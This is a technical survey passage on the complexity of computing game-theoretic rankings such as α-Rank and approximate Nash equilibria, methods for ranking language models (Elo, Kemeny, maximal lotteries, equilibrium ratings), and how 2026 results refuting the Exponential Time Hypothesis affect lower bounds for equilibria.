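Methods that choose matches well still have to compute the ranking afterwards. Yang and colleagues proposed αα-Rank, a replacement for α-Rank that avoids storing the transition matrix. Rashid and colleagues point out that αα-Rank assumes payoffs are free of noise and take little computation to look up.

Let x be a list of trial shares, one for each of the n = k^N profiles. In a stationary distribution, one step of the process leaves every share unchanged. For each profile i, let b_i · x be the amount by which a step would change its share. The solver minimises the average of the squares of these changes:

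(1/n) × Σ_i (b_i · x)².

It picks one profile at random, computes b_i, and adjusts x to make that profile's change smaller, rather than computing the whole sum. Like a row of the transition matrix, b_i has at most N(k − 1) + 1 non-zero entries, or 141 with 20 players and eight strategies each. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the computation per step as proportional to Nk.

The list x is much longer, with 1.15 × 10¹⁸ entries that take up about 9 million terabytes. The matrix has 141 times as many non-zero entries, but the length of x is still exponential in the number of players. The steps also take more computation than they appear to. To keep the shares positive, the formula includes a penalty that depends on 1/x_i for every profile i, so a step as written changes every entry of x.

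A programmer could apply the penalty to a few entries at a time, but changing every entry at least once would still take 8 × 10¹⁵ steps. Until the solver changes a profile's entry, the entry stays at its starting value of 1/n and carries no information about the profile's rank.

To make x shorter, they add a step called an oracle. The solver starts with a random subset of each player's strategies and finds the top-ranked profile of this smaller game. Each player then adds to their subset the best response to that profile from their full set of strategies, and the solver repeats this until the subsets stop growing. With 20 players, x has about a million entries if each ends up with two strategies, but 3.5 billion entries, or 28 gigabytes, if each ends up with three.

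This method is not guaranteed to find α-Rank's top profile. In the card game, if both seats start with only B, the top profile is BB and the best response to B is B, so the process stops, even though AA ranks first in the full game. Yang and colleagues leave convergence for future work and run the method from several random starts. This works well for the card game, where only one of the four single-strategy starts fails, but helps little in the secret-profile game with 20 players. From a single starting profile, the best-response step checks only that profile and its 20 neighbours, so about one start in 50,000 finds the secret.

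### What the tests of αα-Rank measured

Yang and colleagues first checked that αα-Rank reproduced α-Rank's results on three small games. They then ran three larger tests, all on one machine with 64 gigabytes of memory:

| Test | Size | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrices | Up to 10,000 × 10,000 | OpenSpiel's α-Rank, eigenvalue and optimisation software | 1,000 times faster than OpenSpiel, half the memory |
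| Self-driving cars | 5 players, 5 strategies (3,125 profiles) | Power method (repeated multiplication by the matrix) | 10,000 times fewer iterations |
| Ising model | 25 players, 2 strategies (33.6 million profiles) | Standard random simulation | Same change of phase |

The 1,000-fold speed-up is relative to OpenSpiel's default method, which computes a full eigenvalue decomposition. For a dense matrix with n rows, the decomposition takes on the order of n³ operations, or 10¹² here. Multiplying a vector by the matrix takes about 10⁸, so ten multiplications would also be about 1,000 times faster than the decomposition. Ten are more than enough on some random matrices. For example, if the entries are independent and uniformly distributed, and each row is then scaled to sum to 1, every multiplication reduces the error by a factor of more than 100.

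The stationary distribution of such a matrix is also nearly uniform, with a typical share within about 0.6% of 1/10,000. The solver starts from the uniform distribution, so it would begin close to the answer. α-Rank's own matrices can be far harder to solve at large α, because the process may take an extremely long time to leave a sink.

The stopping rule makes the comparison harder to interpret. αα-Rank stopped when the size of the objective's gradient fell below 0.01. With 10,000 states, the squared error's contribution to the gradient is already below 0.0003 at the uniform starting point, both for the random matrices just described and for α-Rank's. The stopping time therefore depends mainly on the penalty terms, whose weight shrinks on a preset schedule. A small gradient is weak evidence that the shares are accurate, whereas the baseline was computing them almost exactly.

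In the driving test, five simulated cars each chose among five driving styles, from "rational" to "dangerous". Yang and colleagues knew beforehand that the best profile was five rational drivers, and their method found it. They note that α-Rank could also have handled a game of this size. The 10,000-fold reduction is in iterations. It does not measure the reduction in time, because an iteration of αα-Rank does different work from an iteration of the power method. The game may also have been easy for a reason other than its size. If rational driving is best for each car whatever the others do, comparing the five styles for one car at a time finds the best profile by checking at most 21 profiles.

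Yang and colleagues called a 25-player game too large for α-Rank on one machine, but its transition matrix would have fitted in their computer's memory if stored in sparse form. The players were the spins in an Ising model, a model of magnetism in which each spin points up or down and tends to align with the others. The matrix has about 872 million non-zero entries, which take up 7 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The power method might still have needed many steps.

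This game also has a structure that makes the matrix unnecessary. If a_j is 1 for a spin that points up and −1 for one that points down, player j's payoff is

h_j a_j + (λ/2) × Σ_(i≠j) a_j a_i.

When a player switches, their payoff changes by exactly as much as the total

Σ_j h_j a_j + (λ/2) × Σ_(pairs i, j) a_i a_j.

α-Rank orders the profiles by this total, by the same argument as for games with a shared payoff. A computer can calculate the total for all 33.6 million profiles in seconds. If λ is positive and every h_j is the same positive number, the top profile has every spin pointing up, so no calculation is needed to find it.

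Yang and colleagues found that their solver's top-ranked profile loses its alignment at high temperature, as a magnet does. This is puzzling because the payoffs do not include temperature. If temperature enters through α, or multiplies every payoff by the same positive number, it does not change which total is largest, so α-Rank's top profile is the same at every temperature. The change they observed must then come from the solver's approximations. One likely reason is that the shares become almost equal when α is small, which makes the top profile hard to identify. The test shows that the solver runs on a game with 33.6 million profiles, but not that it finds α-Rank's answer there.

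### Simulating play and approximating Nash

Hakim and colleagues estimate the probability of reaching each sink equilibrium by simulation. They draw a random starting point, simulate players who gradually shift towards better strategies with some noise, record where play ends up, and repeat this many times. This avoids solving for a stationary distribution over all profiles.

On a laptop, they tested games with random payoffs, 2 to 12 players, and 2 to 12 strategies per player. They cannot have listed every payoff for a game with 12 players and 12 strategies each, since it would have 8.9 trillion profiles. They considered a result good enough when the running average was within 1% of that experiment's final average. Meeting this standard indicates that more simulations would have changed little, but it would not reveal an error that affected all of them, such as stopping each simulation too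 early.

The number of simulations needed does not depend directly on the number of profiles. With two sinks, 2,500 simulations are enough to bring the standard error down to one percentage point, however large the game is. But in the games that encode computer programs, a single simulation can need 2^100 moves to reach a sink. Random payoffs are unlikely to produce such long paths, so these experiments provide little evidence of how the method would perform in games that have them.

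Solvers for approximate Nash equilibria also avoid the long list of shares. They store only each player's probabilities, which is 160 numbers for 20 players with eight strategies each, and estimate payoffs by sampling. In 2021, Ian Gemp and co-authors introduced one such solver, ADIDAS, which follows the logit path by reducing the average amount that players could gain by deviating. They tested it on games with up to seven players and 21 strategies each, or 1.8 billion profiles. Sampling gives biased estimates of which direction to move, so they could not guarantee that ADIDAS reaches an equilibrium. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras later designed an objective that sampling can estimate without bias, but minimising it is still a non-convex problem. The 2025 rating method of Liu, Gemp and colleagues also follows a version of the logit path.

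Their answers are at least easy to check. With payoffs between 0 and 1, about 1,750 runs for each of the 160 strategies, or 280,000 in total, can estimate every payoff to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An evaluator can then measure, to within 0.1, how much any player could gain by deviating. No similarly quick test exists for α-Rank's top profile, because a better one could be anywhere among the 1.15 × 10¹⁸ profiles.

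All of these solvers reduce the computation each step takes, but total computation also depends on the number of steps. The table compares the solvers for 20 players with eight strategies each.

| Method | Numbers stored | Work per step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-Rank by the power method | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | Every stored number | Can grow exponentially with α |
| αα-Rank without the oracle | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 141 shares, or all of them with the full penalty | At least 8 × 10¹⁵ to change every share |
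| Regret-minimising play, ε = 0.1 | 160 weights, plus the profiles played | 160 payoff queries | About 9,200 per attempt, with at least a 50% chance of success |
| Nash solver that samples payoffs | 160 probabilities | As many runs as the evaluator chooses | No polynomial bound for games in general |

Only regret-minimising play is guaranteed to finish in a small number of steps that each need few simulator runs, but the evaluator cannot choose which correlated equilibrium it finds. The Nash solvers need equally few runs per step, but Babichenko's theorem sets a lower bound on the total number of runs. If the number of runs per step grows only polynomially with the number of players, the number of steps must grow exponentially in some games.

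## Ranking language models by votes and by game-theoretic ratings

Evaluators usually compare language models two at a time, so the number of profiles grows only quadratically with the number of models. A pool of 39 models gives 39² = 1,521 profiles. The hard part is turning conflicting results into one ranking, and how hard that is depends on the number of models.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

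Most leaderboards give each model a single score r and assume that model i beats model j with probability

p_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and chess players know it as Elo, after Arpad Elo. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Elo's system updates the scores after each game, but leaderboards usually fit all the scores at once, choosing those that make the observed results most probable. This is a form of logistic regression with one unknown per model, which a computer can solve quickly even for thousands of models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 language models this way from their play in games. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first with 424, about 63 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, which on the usual scale means winning 59% of the games between them.

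A single score per model cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points, so the first two results would put A 294 points above C and give A an 84% chance of beating it, when the true figure is 30%. The best fit gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. The tie is reasonable, and Nash averaging gives the same one, but the scores hide that each model usually beats one of the others.

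Elo can also give a questionable order when there is no cycle. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so if every pair meets equally often, the model with more wins gets the higher score, regardless of which models it beat. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five votes, which could be five tasks that each rank three models. Two tasks rank them A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. Model C is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it wins its head-to-head comparison with every other model, in this case by three tasks to two. But A has seven wins in total, five over B and two over C, while C has only six. The fitted scores put A about 53 points above C and predict that A will win 58% of their comparisons, although it won 40%.

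The scores also depend on which other models are in the pool. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time.

### The ranking with the fewest disagreements

John Kemeny proposed a different rule in 1959, which is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Suppose an evaluator compares four models 100 times per pair. Each cell shows how often the model in that row won:

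| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60 | 35 | 75 | 170 |
| **B** | 40 | – | 70 | 65 | 175 |
| **C** | 65 | 30 | – | 42 | 137 |
| **D** | 25 | 35 | 58 | – | 118 |

Elo orders the models by total wins, which gives B, A, C, D. This ranking contradicts 273 of the 600 comparisons, including the 60 that A won against B. Of the 24 possible rankings, the one with the fewest contradictions is A, B, D, C, with 237. It puts C last even though C beats A 65 to 35.

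The reason is clearer if one draws an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser and labels it with the margin. The arrows are A→B (20), B→C (40), C→A (30), A→D (50), B→D (30) and D→C (16). They form three cycles: A→B→C→A, A→D→C→A and A→B→D→C→A. Every ranking contradicts at least the minority of comparisons in each pair, which total 207. Each arrow that points from a lower-ranked model to a higher-ranked one adds its margin to that total. Reversing the weakest arrow in each cycle means reversing A→B and D→C, which adds 36 contradicted comparisons. Reversing C→A alone breaks all three cycles and adds only 30.

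The minimum feedback arc set problem is to find the lowest-weight set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. Richard Karp included the version for general graphs in his 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems. Cynthia Dwork and co-authors showed in 2001 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with only four voters, each of whom ranks all the candidates. In model evaluation, the four voters could be four benchmarks. The input is short (four rankings and a table of pairwise results), so the hardness does not come from an exponentially large payoff table.

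Even so, exact answers are within reach for the number of models on a typical leaderboard. One way is to write the problem as an integer program. Let x_ij be 1 if model i ranks above model j and 0 otherwise, and let w_ji be the number of times j beat i. The program is:

- minimise Σ w_ji x_ij, subject to
- x_ij + x_ji = 1 for every pair
- x_ij + x_jk + x_ki ≤ 2 for every three models (the ranking contains no cycle).

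For 39 models, this involves 741 yes-or-no choices and 18,278 conditions on triples. In 1984 Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt applied a method of this kind to the same problem in economics, ordering industries from suppliers to customers. They solved every table they had, including some with 60 industries.

Smaller pools do not need an integer program. An algorithm can find the best order for every subset of the models, using the orders already found for subsets with one model fewer. With 25 models there are 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings but only 33.5 million subsets, which a laptop can handle.

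Real results are often easier still to rank. If every model in one group beats every model outside it, an algorithm can rank the group separately and place it on top. The difficulty therefore depends on the size of the largest group of models linked by cycles. If there are no cycles, the Kemeny ranking places each model above every model it beats.

Good approximations also exist if every pair has met equally often. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved in 2006 that ordering candidates by total wins gives at most five times the minimum number of disagreements. This bound applies to Elo, which ranks by total wins on such data. In the four-model example, Elo's ranking has only 15% more disagreements than the minimum. A year later, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the minimum. Its running time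 rises extremely fast as the permitted error shrinks, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

### Sparse comparisons and the Unique Games Conjecture

These guarantees need a complete table of pairwise results. Broadly, an algorithm can try every order of a small random sample of models, then place each remaining model by its results against the sample. If most pairs have never been compared, the sample may provide no information about where the remaining models belong.

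For sparse tables, the best algorithms known guarantee only an error factor that grows slowly with the number of models. Until October 2026, the evidence that no constant factor is possible rested mainly on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values and each condition links two variables, so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. One such condition is "y is one more than x, counting round a clock". If all the conditions can hold at once, the puzzle can be solved easily by guessing one variable and working out the others from it. The conjecture states that for any small ε and δ, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell nearly solvable puzzles, in which some assignment meets a fraction 1 − ε of the conditions, from puzzles in which no assignment meets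 more than a fraction δ.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026 that the *OpenAI Math Collection* describes as a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean.

Theorists had already shown that the conjecture implies two hardness results for rankings. For any constant C, it is NP-hard to find a feedback arc set at most C times as large as the smallest. It is also NP-hard to distinguish data where some ranking agrees with 99% of the comparisons from data where no ranking agrees with more than 51%. Any ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half of the comparisons, and in the worst case an efficient algorithm can guarantee almost nothing beyond that, even if a nearly perfect ranking exists. Both results depended on the conjecture before October and now depend only on P ≠ NP.

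The same collection contains a second route to the first statement, through a direct proof, without unique games, that no constant factor is achievable for feedback vertex set in directed graphs unless P = NP. That problem is to delete as few points as possible so that no cycle remains. It becomes the problem about arrows when each point is split into an entrance and an exit joined by a single arrow. Deleting a point then means deleting its joining arrow. A solution that deletes any other arrow can delete the joining arrow at its head instead, because every cycle that uses the first also uses the second. The two problems therefore have solutions of the same size.

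The hardness proof becomes relevant when thousands of entrants have each met only a few others. It does not affect complete tables, and it matters little for small sparse ones. *GENSTRAT* (2026), for example, ranks 12 language models by how many chips they win from one another in card games, and only 47 of the 66 possible pairs met. An exact Kemeny ranking would still take a fraction of a second, because 12 models have only 4,096 subsets to check.

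### Tasks as voters

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* treats each task or match as a voter that ranks the agents taking part, and applies nine established voting rules. For m agents, the paper lists running times that grow as m for plurality, m² for Copeland's rule (which counts how many opponents each agent beats), m³ for two others, and m! for Kemeny. The m! figure comes from trying every ranking, and the algorithm that works through subsets scales better.

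The paper recommends a rule called maximal lotteries. Two players each choose an agent, and each player's payoff is the margin by which voters prefer that player's agent to the other's. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so a linear program finds an equilibrium. To get a full ranking, the evaluator puts the agents with positive probability in the top group, removes them, and solves the game again for the rest. In the four-model example, the first equilibrium uses A, B and C with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, which leaves D alone in the second group. Sorting the first group by probability gives A, B, C, D, which differs from both the Elo and Kemeny rankings.

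The paper calls maximal lotteries "polynomial in the size of the evaluation data". This is correct, and the number of players does not affect it because the game always has two. In one test, 25 language models competed on the eight tasks of AgentBench, which include using databases and shopping online, giving a game with 625 profiles. GPT-4 came first, and each of the next five models won more tasks than it lost against every model ranked below it.

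Nash averaging on the same data used a game with 200 profiles, in which one player chose a model and the other a task. The task player put 86.5% of its probability on web shopping, the only task that GPT-4 did not win, and the rest on one other task. GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other six tasks did not affect the ratings.

The largest test used 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-seat negotiation game, played by 52,958 people. A payoff table with a player for each seat would need about 8 × 10³³ numbers. The voting methods avoid this by treating each game as a ranking of its seven participants. The table of margins for maximal lotteries still has 52,958² entries, or about 2.8 billion (the paper says about 2.8 million). In their later work, Lanctot and colleagues say that maximal lotteries cannot run on this dataset. However, each game compares only 21 pairs, so at most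 1.3 million entries are non-zero, and a solver that skips the zeros might still work.

Lanctot and colleagues designed Soft Condorcet Optimization for data like these. It gives each agent a rating θ, as Elo does, but minimises a smoothed count of disagreements:

Σ N(a, b) / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ)),

where N(a, b) is the number of votes that place a above b. When τ is small compared with the gaps between ratings, each term is close to N(a, b) if b has the higher rating and close to 0 otherwise, so the sum approaches Kemeny's count. The method stores only one number per agent and improves the ratings a few votes at a time. Lanctot and colleagues proved that if there is a Condorcet winner, the best ratings put it first. In the example with five votes, the method ranks C above A.

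The NP-hardness reappears in the search for the best ratings. The sum is not convex, so adjusting the ratings step by step can end at a poor solution. An alternative solver with a guarantee may take exponential time, and it often failed numerically with five or more candidates. On 865 real sets of votes with up to ten candidates, the step-by-step method came close to the exact Kemeny ranking, ordering an average of 0 to 4.3% of pairs differently, depending on the number of candidates. The comparison with exact rankings stopped at ten candidates, well below the sizes that integer programming can solve. For larger sets, the measure was how often the method put the Condorcet winner first when one existed. It did so at least 92% of the time with up to 500 candidates, but only 56% of the time with more than 500.

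The Diplomacy test fits a ranking to 28,049 games and uses it to predict the order of finish in the other 3,000. A random ranking would get 10.5 of the 21 pairs of players in each game wrong on average. Elo and Copeland's rule got 8.34 wrong, and Soft Condorcet Optimization got 8.10. A convex variant got 8.05 wrong and always converges, but like Elo it ranks A above C in the example with five votes. The improvement over Elo is real but small compared with how unpredictable the games are.

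### Prompts as players

Voting counts every task equally, so ten similar tasks have ten times the influence of one. Two groups at Google DeepMind see this as a flaw and add a third player to the game to choose the task or prompt.

Marris and colleagues applied their deviation ratings to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. They set up a three-player game in which two players each choose a language model and the third chooses a task. A model player earns the difference between its model's score on that task and the other model's. The task player earns the size of that difference, so it does better by choosing tasks that separate the models. With m models there are 18m² profiles, or 28,800 for a pool of 40. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place because each had its own strengths, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Elo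 gave nearly the same scores as a plain average.

Marris and colleagues use "scalable" to mean that redundant data do not change the ratings, so an evaluator can add every available task without checking for duplicates. This makes curation easier, but the linear programs still grow with the number of profiles, except where duplicates can be merged.

Liu and colleagues built a similar game from 500 prompts and 17 models. Its two model players, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king earns between −1 and 1 depending on whose answer is better, and the rebel earns the opposite, except that it always gets −1 for choosing the same model as the king. To test the ratings, they added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model had dropped well down the Elo ranking by 250 copies, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ratings even with 500. Its first place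 is weak evidence of its quality, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

Their claim to handle tens of thousands of prompts is about computation, but collecting enough judgements to fill in the payoffs may become impractical first. They asked for eight judgements per prompt for each pair of models, which makes 544,000 for this game. With 30,000 prompts and 50 models, the same procedure would need 294 million. If a fourth player chose among ten judges, the numbers of judgements and profiles would both rise tenfold.

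| Method | Players | Size of a test | What grows cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | Two, each choosing a model | 625 profiles | Number of models, in polynomial time |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | None, since it fits ratings to votes | 52,958 ratings | Number of entrants, without a guarantee of the best ranking |
| Deviation ratings | Two choose models, one chooses a task | 18m² profiles for m models | Number of duplicates, which leave the ratings unchanged |
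| Equilibrium ratings of Liu and colleagues | Two choose models, one chooses a prompt | 144,500 profiles | Number of prompts, up to tens of thousands |

Researchers disagree about whether ignoring copies of tasks is an advantage. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that it leaves the evaluator no way to give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues reply that on a site where anyone can submit prompts, the number of copies is weak evidence of importance. Votes seem the better choice when the duplicates reflect what users need, as when half of a company's queries really are about code. The equilibrium ratings are safer if strangers can flood the prompt set.

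### How much the method matters in practice

Different ranking methods have ordered models similarly on recent leaderboards. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* compared its Elo ranking of 39 models with rankings from six other ways of combining the results. Each alternative ordered between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models differently from Elo and kept at least four of Elo's top five. The study's confidence intervals left 48 pairs unresolved, which is more than any change of method reordered, though the reordered pairs were not necessarily among those 48.

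*Game Arena* (2026) ranks language models using 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. It reduces each game to head-to-head results, which avoids building a payoff table for a whole group of players but discards information about who played with whom. Smaller samples contained cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the full data contain none. Chance can easily produce cycles in small samples. Three equally strong models form one a quarter of the time if luck decides each head-to-head result.

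Elo, Copeland's rule, another voting rule and a game-theoretic rating all put the Werewolf models in the same order. *Game Arena* describes the lack of cycles as ideal for Elo. Without cycles, the Kemeny ranking is easy to find, but Elo may not agree with it. The example with five votes has no cycles either, and the two rankings differ there. An evaluator with a new pool of models would therefore have to check the agreement again. In *GENSTRAT*, 41 of the 47 pairs that met had results consistent with the overall ranking, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. For the 19 pairs that never met, the order depends entirely on results against other opponents and on the assumption that one score per model is enough.

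## What the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some lower bounds for equilibria assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. The hardness results for rankings now need only the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP. Sampling finds an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game in quasipolynomial time, and researchers wanted to show that no method is much faster. They needed the stronger assumption because P ≠ NP can rule out only polynomial-time methods.

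### The hypothesis and the algorithms that refute it

Trying every assignment of a 3SAT formula with n variables takes about 2^n steps. Faster algorithms have existed for decades. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. They hypothesized that for some fixed δ above 0, every algorithm for 3SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps on some formulas.

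An internal Claude model found an algorithm that breaks this limit on 16 October, with no human input, according to Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own on 26 October. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state the result, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula in time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, OpenAI's bound improves to 2^(O(n/√(log n))). In both cases the exponent is n divided by a function that grows without limit, so for every δ > 0, it falls below δn once n is large enough. That function grows very slowly. With natural logarithms, √(log n) is 3.7 for a million variables and 13.6 for 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

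Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one of OpenAI's two methods with the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃).

Five of the formula's eight assignments satisfy it. If the clauses shared no variables, we could count the solutions of each and multiply. To separate them, the method replaces x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. It then scores each clause "a or b" as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), multiplies the two scores, and adds up the products over all eight assignments, which gives 5 − 2T.

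At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the formula splits and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, and extending the line back to T = 0 gives 5, the number of solutions of the original formula. For larger formulas the total is a polynomial of higher degree. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value and several derivatives at points where the formula nearly splits. Most of the computation goes into the derivatives.

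### The best approximate equilibrium

In 2015, Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved that finding an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff in a two-player game takes quasipolynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

Proofs of this kind use birthday repetition, which turns a formula into a game where each strategy assigns values to a block of variables. Suppose the formula has 10,000 variables on each side, and each variable shares one constraint with each of three variables on the other side, for 30,000 constraints. If each player picks a random block of 100 variables from their side, the two blocks contain both ends of three constraints on average. The players' payoffs can then depend on whether their values satisfy those constraints.

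A block of √n variables has 2^√n possible assignments so, ignoring smaller factors, each player has N = 2^√n strategies, and N^(log N) = 2^n. An algorithm that solved the game much faster than N^(log N) would therefore solve the formula much faster than 2^n.

The October algorithms refute the assumption behind the 2015 theorem but do not come close to contradicting its conclusion. A polynomial-time algorithm for the best approximate equilibrium would solve 3SAT in roughly 2^√n steps. For 10,000 variables, that exponent is 100, while the October algorithms' exponent, n/√(log n), is about 3,300.

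Brunner and colleagues show how to recover most such results from an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. An equivalent form states that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. The October algorithms are too slow to violate it. Brunner and colleagues prove that many lower bounds survive with slightly smaller exponents, although a *WIRED* headline called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

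The theorem covers reductions that take less than exponential time, such as the one from 2015. Applied to that reduction, it rules out finding the best approximate equilibrium in time N^((log N)^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε above 0. The original bound was only slightly stronger.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis could also be false. If the true time for 3SAT were 2^(n^β) for some β below 1, the same calculation would give a lower bound of about N^((log N)^(2β−1)), which is more than polynomial only when β is above 1/2. With β = 0.9, for example, the bound is N^((log N)^0.8). Dias and Lima proved that one form of OpenAI's method takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c, on random formulas with more than three clauses per variable. This leaves room for an improvement that would violate the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and the limit doesn't apply to OpenAI's other methods.

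### The separate hypothesis for PPAD

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, dropped the requirement of a high total payoff. He proved that for some fixed ε, finding any ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game takes time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to 0 as the game grows. He reduced from End-of-the-Line, the path problem that defines PPAD, instead of from 3SAT.

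His assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, is that End-of-the-Line takes time 2^(Ω̃(n)), where n is the size of the two circuits that describe the path. The tilde means the bound holds up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so the hypothesis is consistent with algorithms that take 2^(n/(log n)^c) steps for some fixed c.

The October algorithms apply to End-of-the-Line. A formula can encode the problem with one variable for each bit of the unknown string and one for each gate of the circuits. A few clauses per gate make the gates work correctly, and another clause requires that the string end a path. The algorithm counts the solutions, fixes one bit, counts again, and continues until it finds a complete string. With n gates, this takes 2^(O(n/√(log n))) steps.

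That would refute a hypothesis of 2^(δn), but it is within the allowance for logarithmic factors. Deng and colleagues make the same point and conclude that the October results do not directly contradict the hypothesis for PPAD. Versions with c below 1/2 are false if n counts gates, but Rubinstein's theorem does not depend on them, because his o(1) term absorbs any fixed power of log n.

The new algorithm may be no faster than trying every string. If the strings have 1,000 bits and the circuits have 100,000 gates, there are 2^1000 strings to try. The formula has more than 100,000 variables, so the exponent in the new bound is about 29,000 even if the hidden constant is 1.

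The hypothesis for PPAD is still open, and it is a stronger assumption than the Satisfiability Hypothesis. An algorithm that solved 3SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps would solve End-of-the-Line about as quickly, refuting both hypotheses. But nobody knows how to derive the hardness of End-of-the-Line from the hardness of 3SAT.

In 2016 Rubinstein gave two reasons to think a refutation was unlikely. First, researchers widely relied on the corresponding hypothesis for 3SAT, which is now known to be false. Second, algorithms that can only query the path need exponentially many queries. This bound still holds, but it does not apply to algorithms that read the circuits, as the October algorithms do.

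### The PCP theorem for PPAD

Approximation makes birthday repetition harder to use. Players can violate a small fraction of the constraints and still be in an approximate equilibrium, so the original problem has to stay hard even when a solution may violate some of its constraints. For 3SAT, the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem guarantees this. It gives a way to convert any formula into one that is either satisfiable or has no assignment that avoids violating at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

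*Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) explains that birthday repetition did not carry over to Nash equilibria because PPAD had no such theorem. The usual theorem separates formulas that have solutions from formulas that don't, but problems in PPAD always have a solution. Rubinstein worked around the missing theorem with a special construction based on error-correcting codes.

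Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had conjectured a PCP theorem for PPAD in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). The conjecture concerns networks of arithmetic gates whose outputs can feed back into their inputs. As stated in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), it says that it is PPAD-hard to find values for the wires that satisfy all but some fixed fraction of the gates, each to within some fixed error.

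OpenAI proved a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection*. "Quasilinear" means that a path problem of size n becomes a network of size n times a power of log n. Lower bounds on running time depend on this increase being small. If the network had size M = n², the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD would imply only that the network problem takes about 2^√M steps. Birthday repetition would turn it into a game with about 2^√M strategies, so the lower bound would be at most polynomial in the number of strategies.

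The theorem makes several conditional results unconditional, apart from the usual assumption that PPAD ≠ P. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles and the Need for a PCP* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) assumed the conjecture to prove that some market equilibria are hard to find even if each buyer's purchases need only be close to the best they can afford. Another result that assumed it, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the 2015 paper, concerns games with many players. Each player has two strategies, interacts with at most three others, and receives the sum of the payoffs from each interaction. In these games, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies that leave at most a small fixed fraction of players dissatisfied. By contrast, Arieli and Babichenko's search finds such strategies in polynomial time when every payoff is listed and the number of strategies per player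 is fixed.

Combined with the hypothesis for PPAD, the theorem also shows how the running time must grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) considers two-player games in which ε falls towards 0 as N grows, but more slowly than 1/√N. The sampling method takes N^(O(log N/ε²)) steps, while ordinary birthday repetition gives a lower bound of only about N^(log N/ε). The lower bound is weaker because, with m variables on each side, two blocks of k variables share only about k²/m constraints. A small k dilutes the payoffs, so k must be at least about √(εm) for an error of ε to be informative. Since log N is roughly k, m is about (log N)²/ε.

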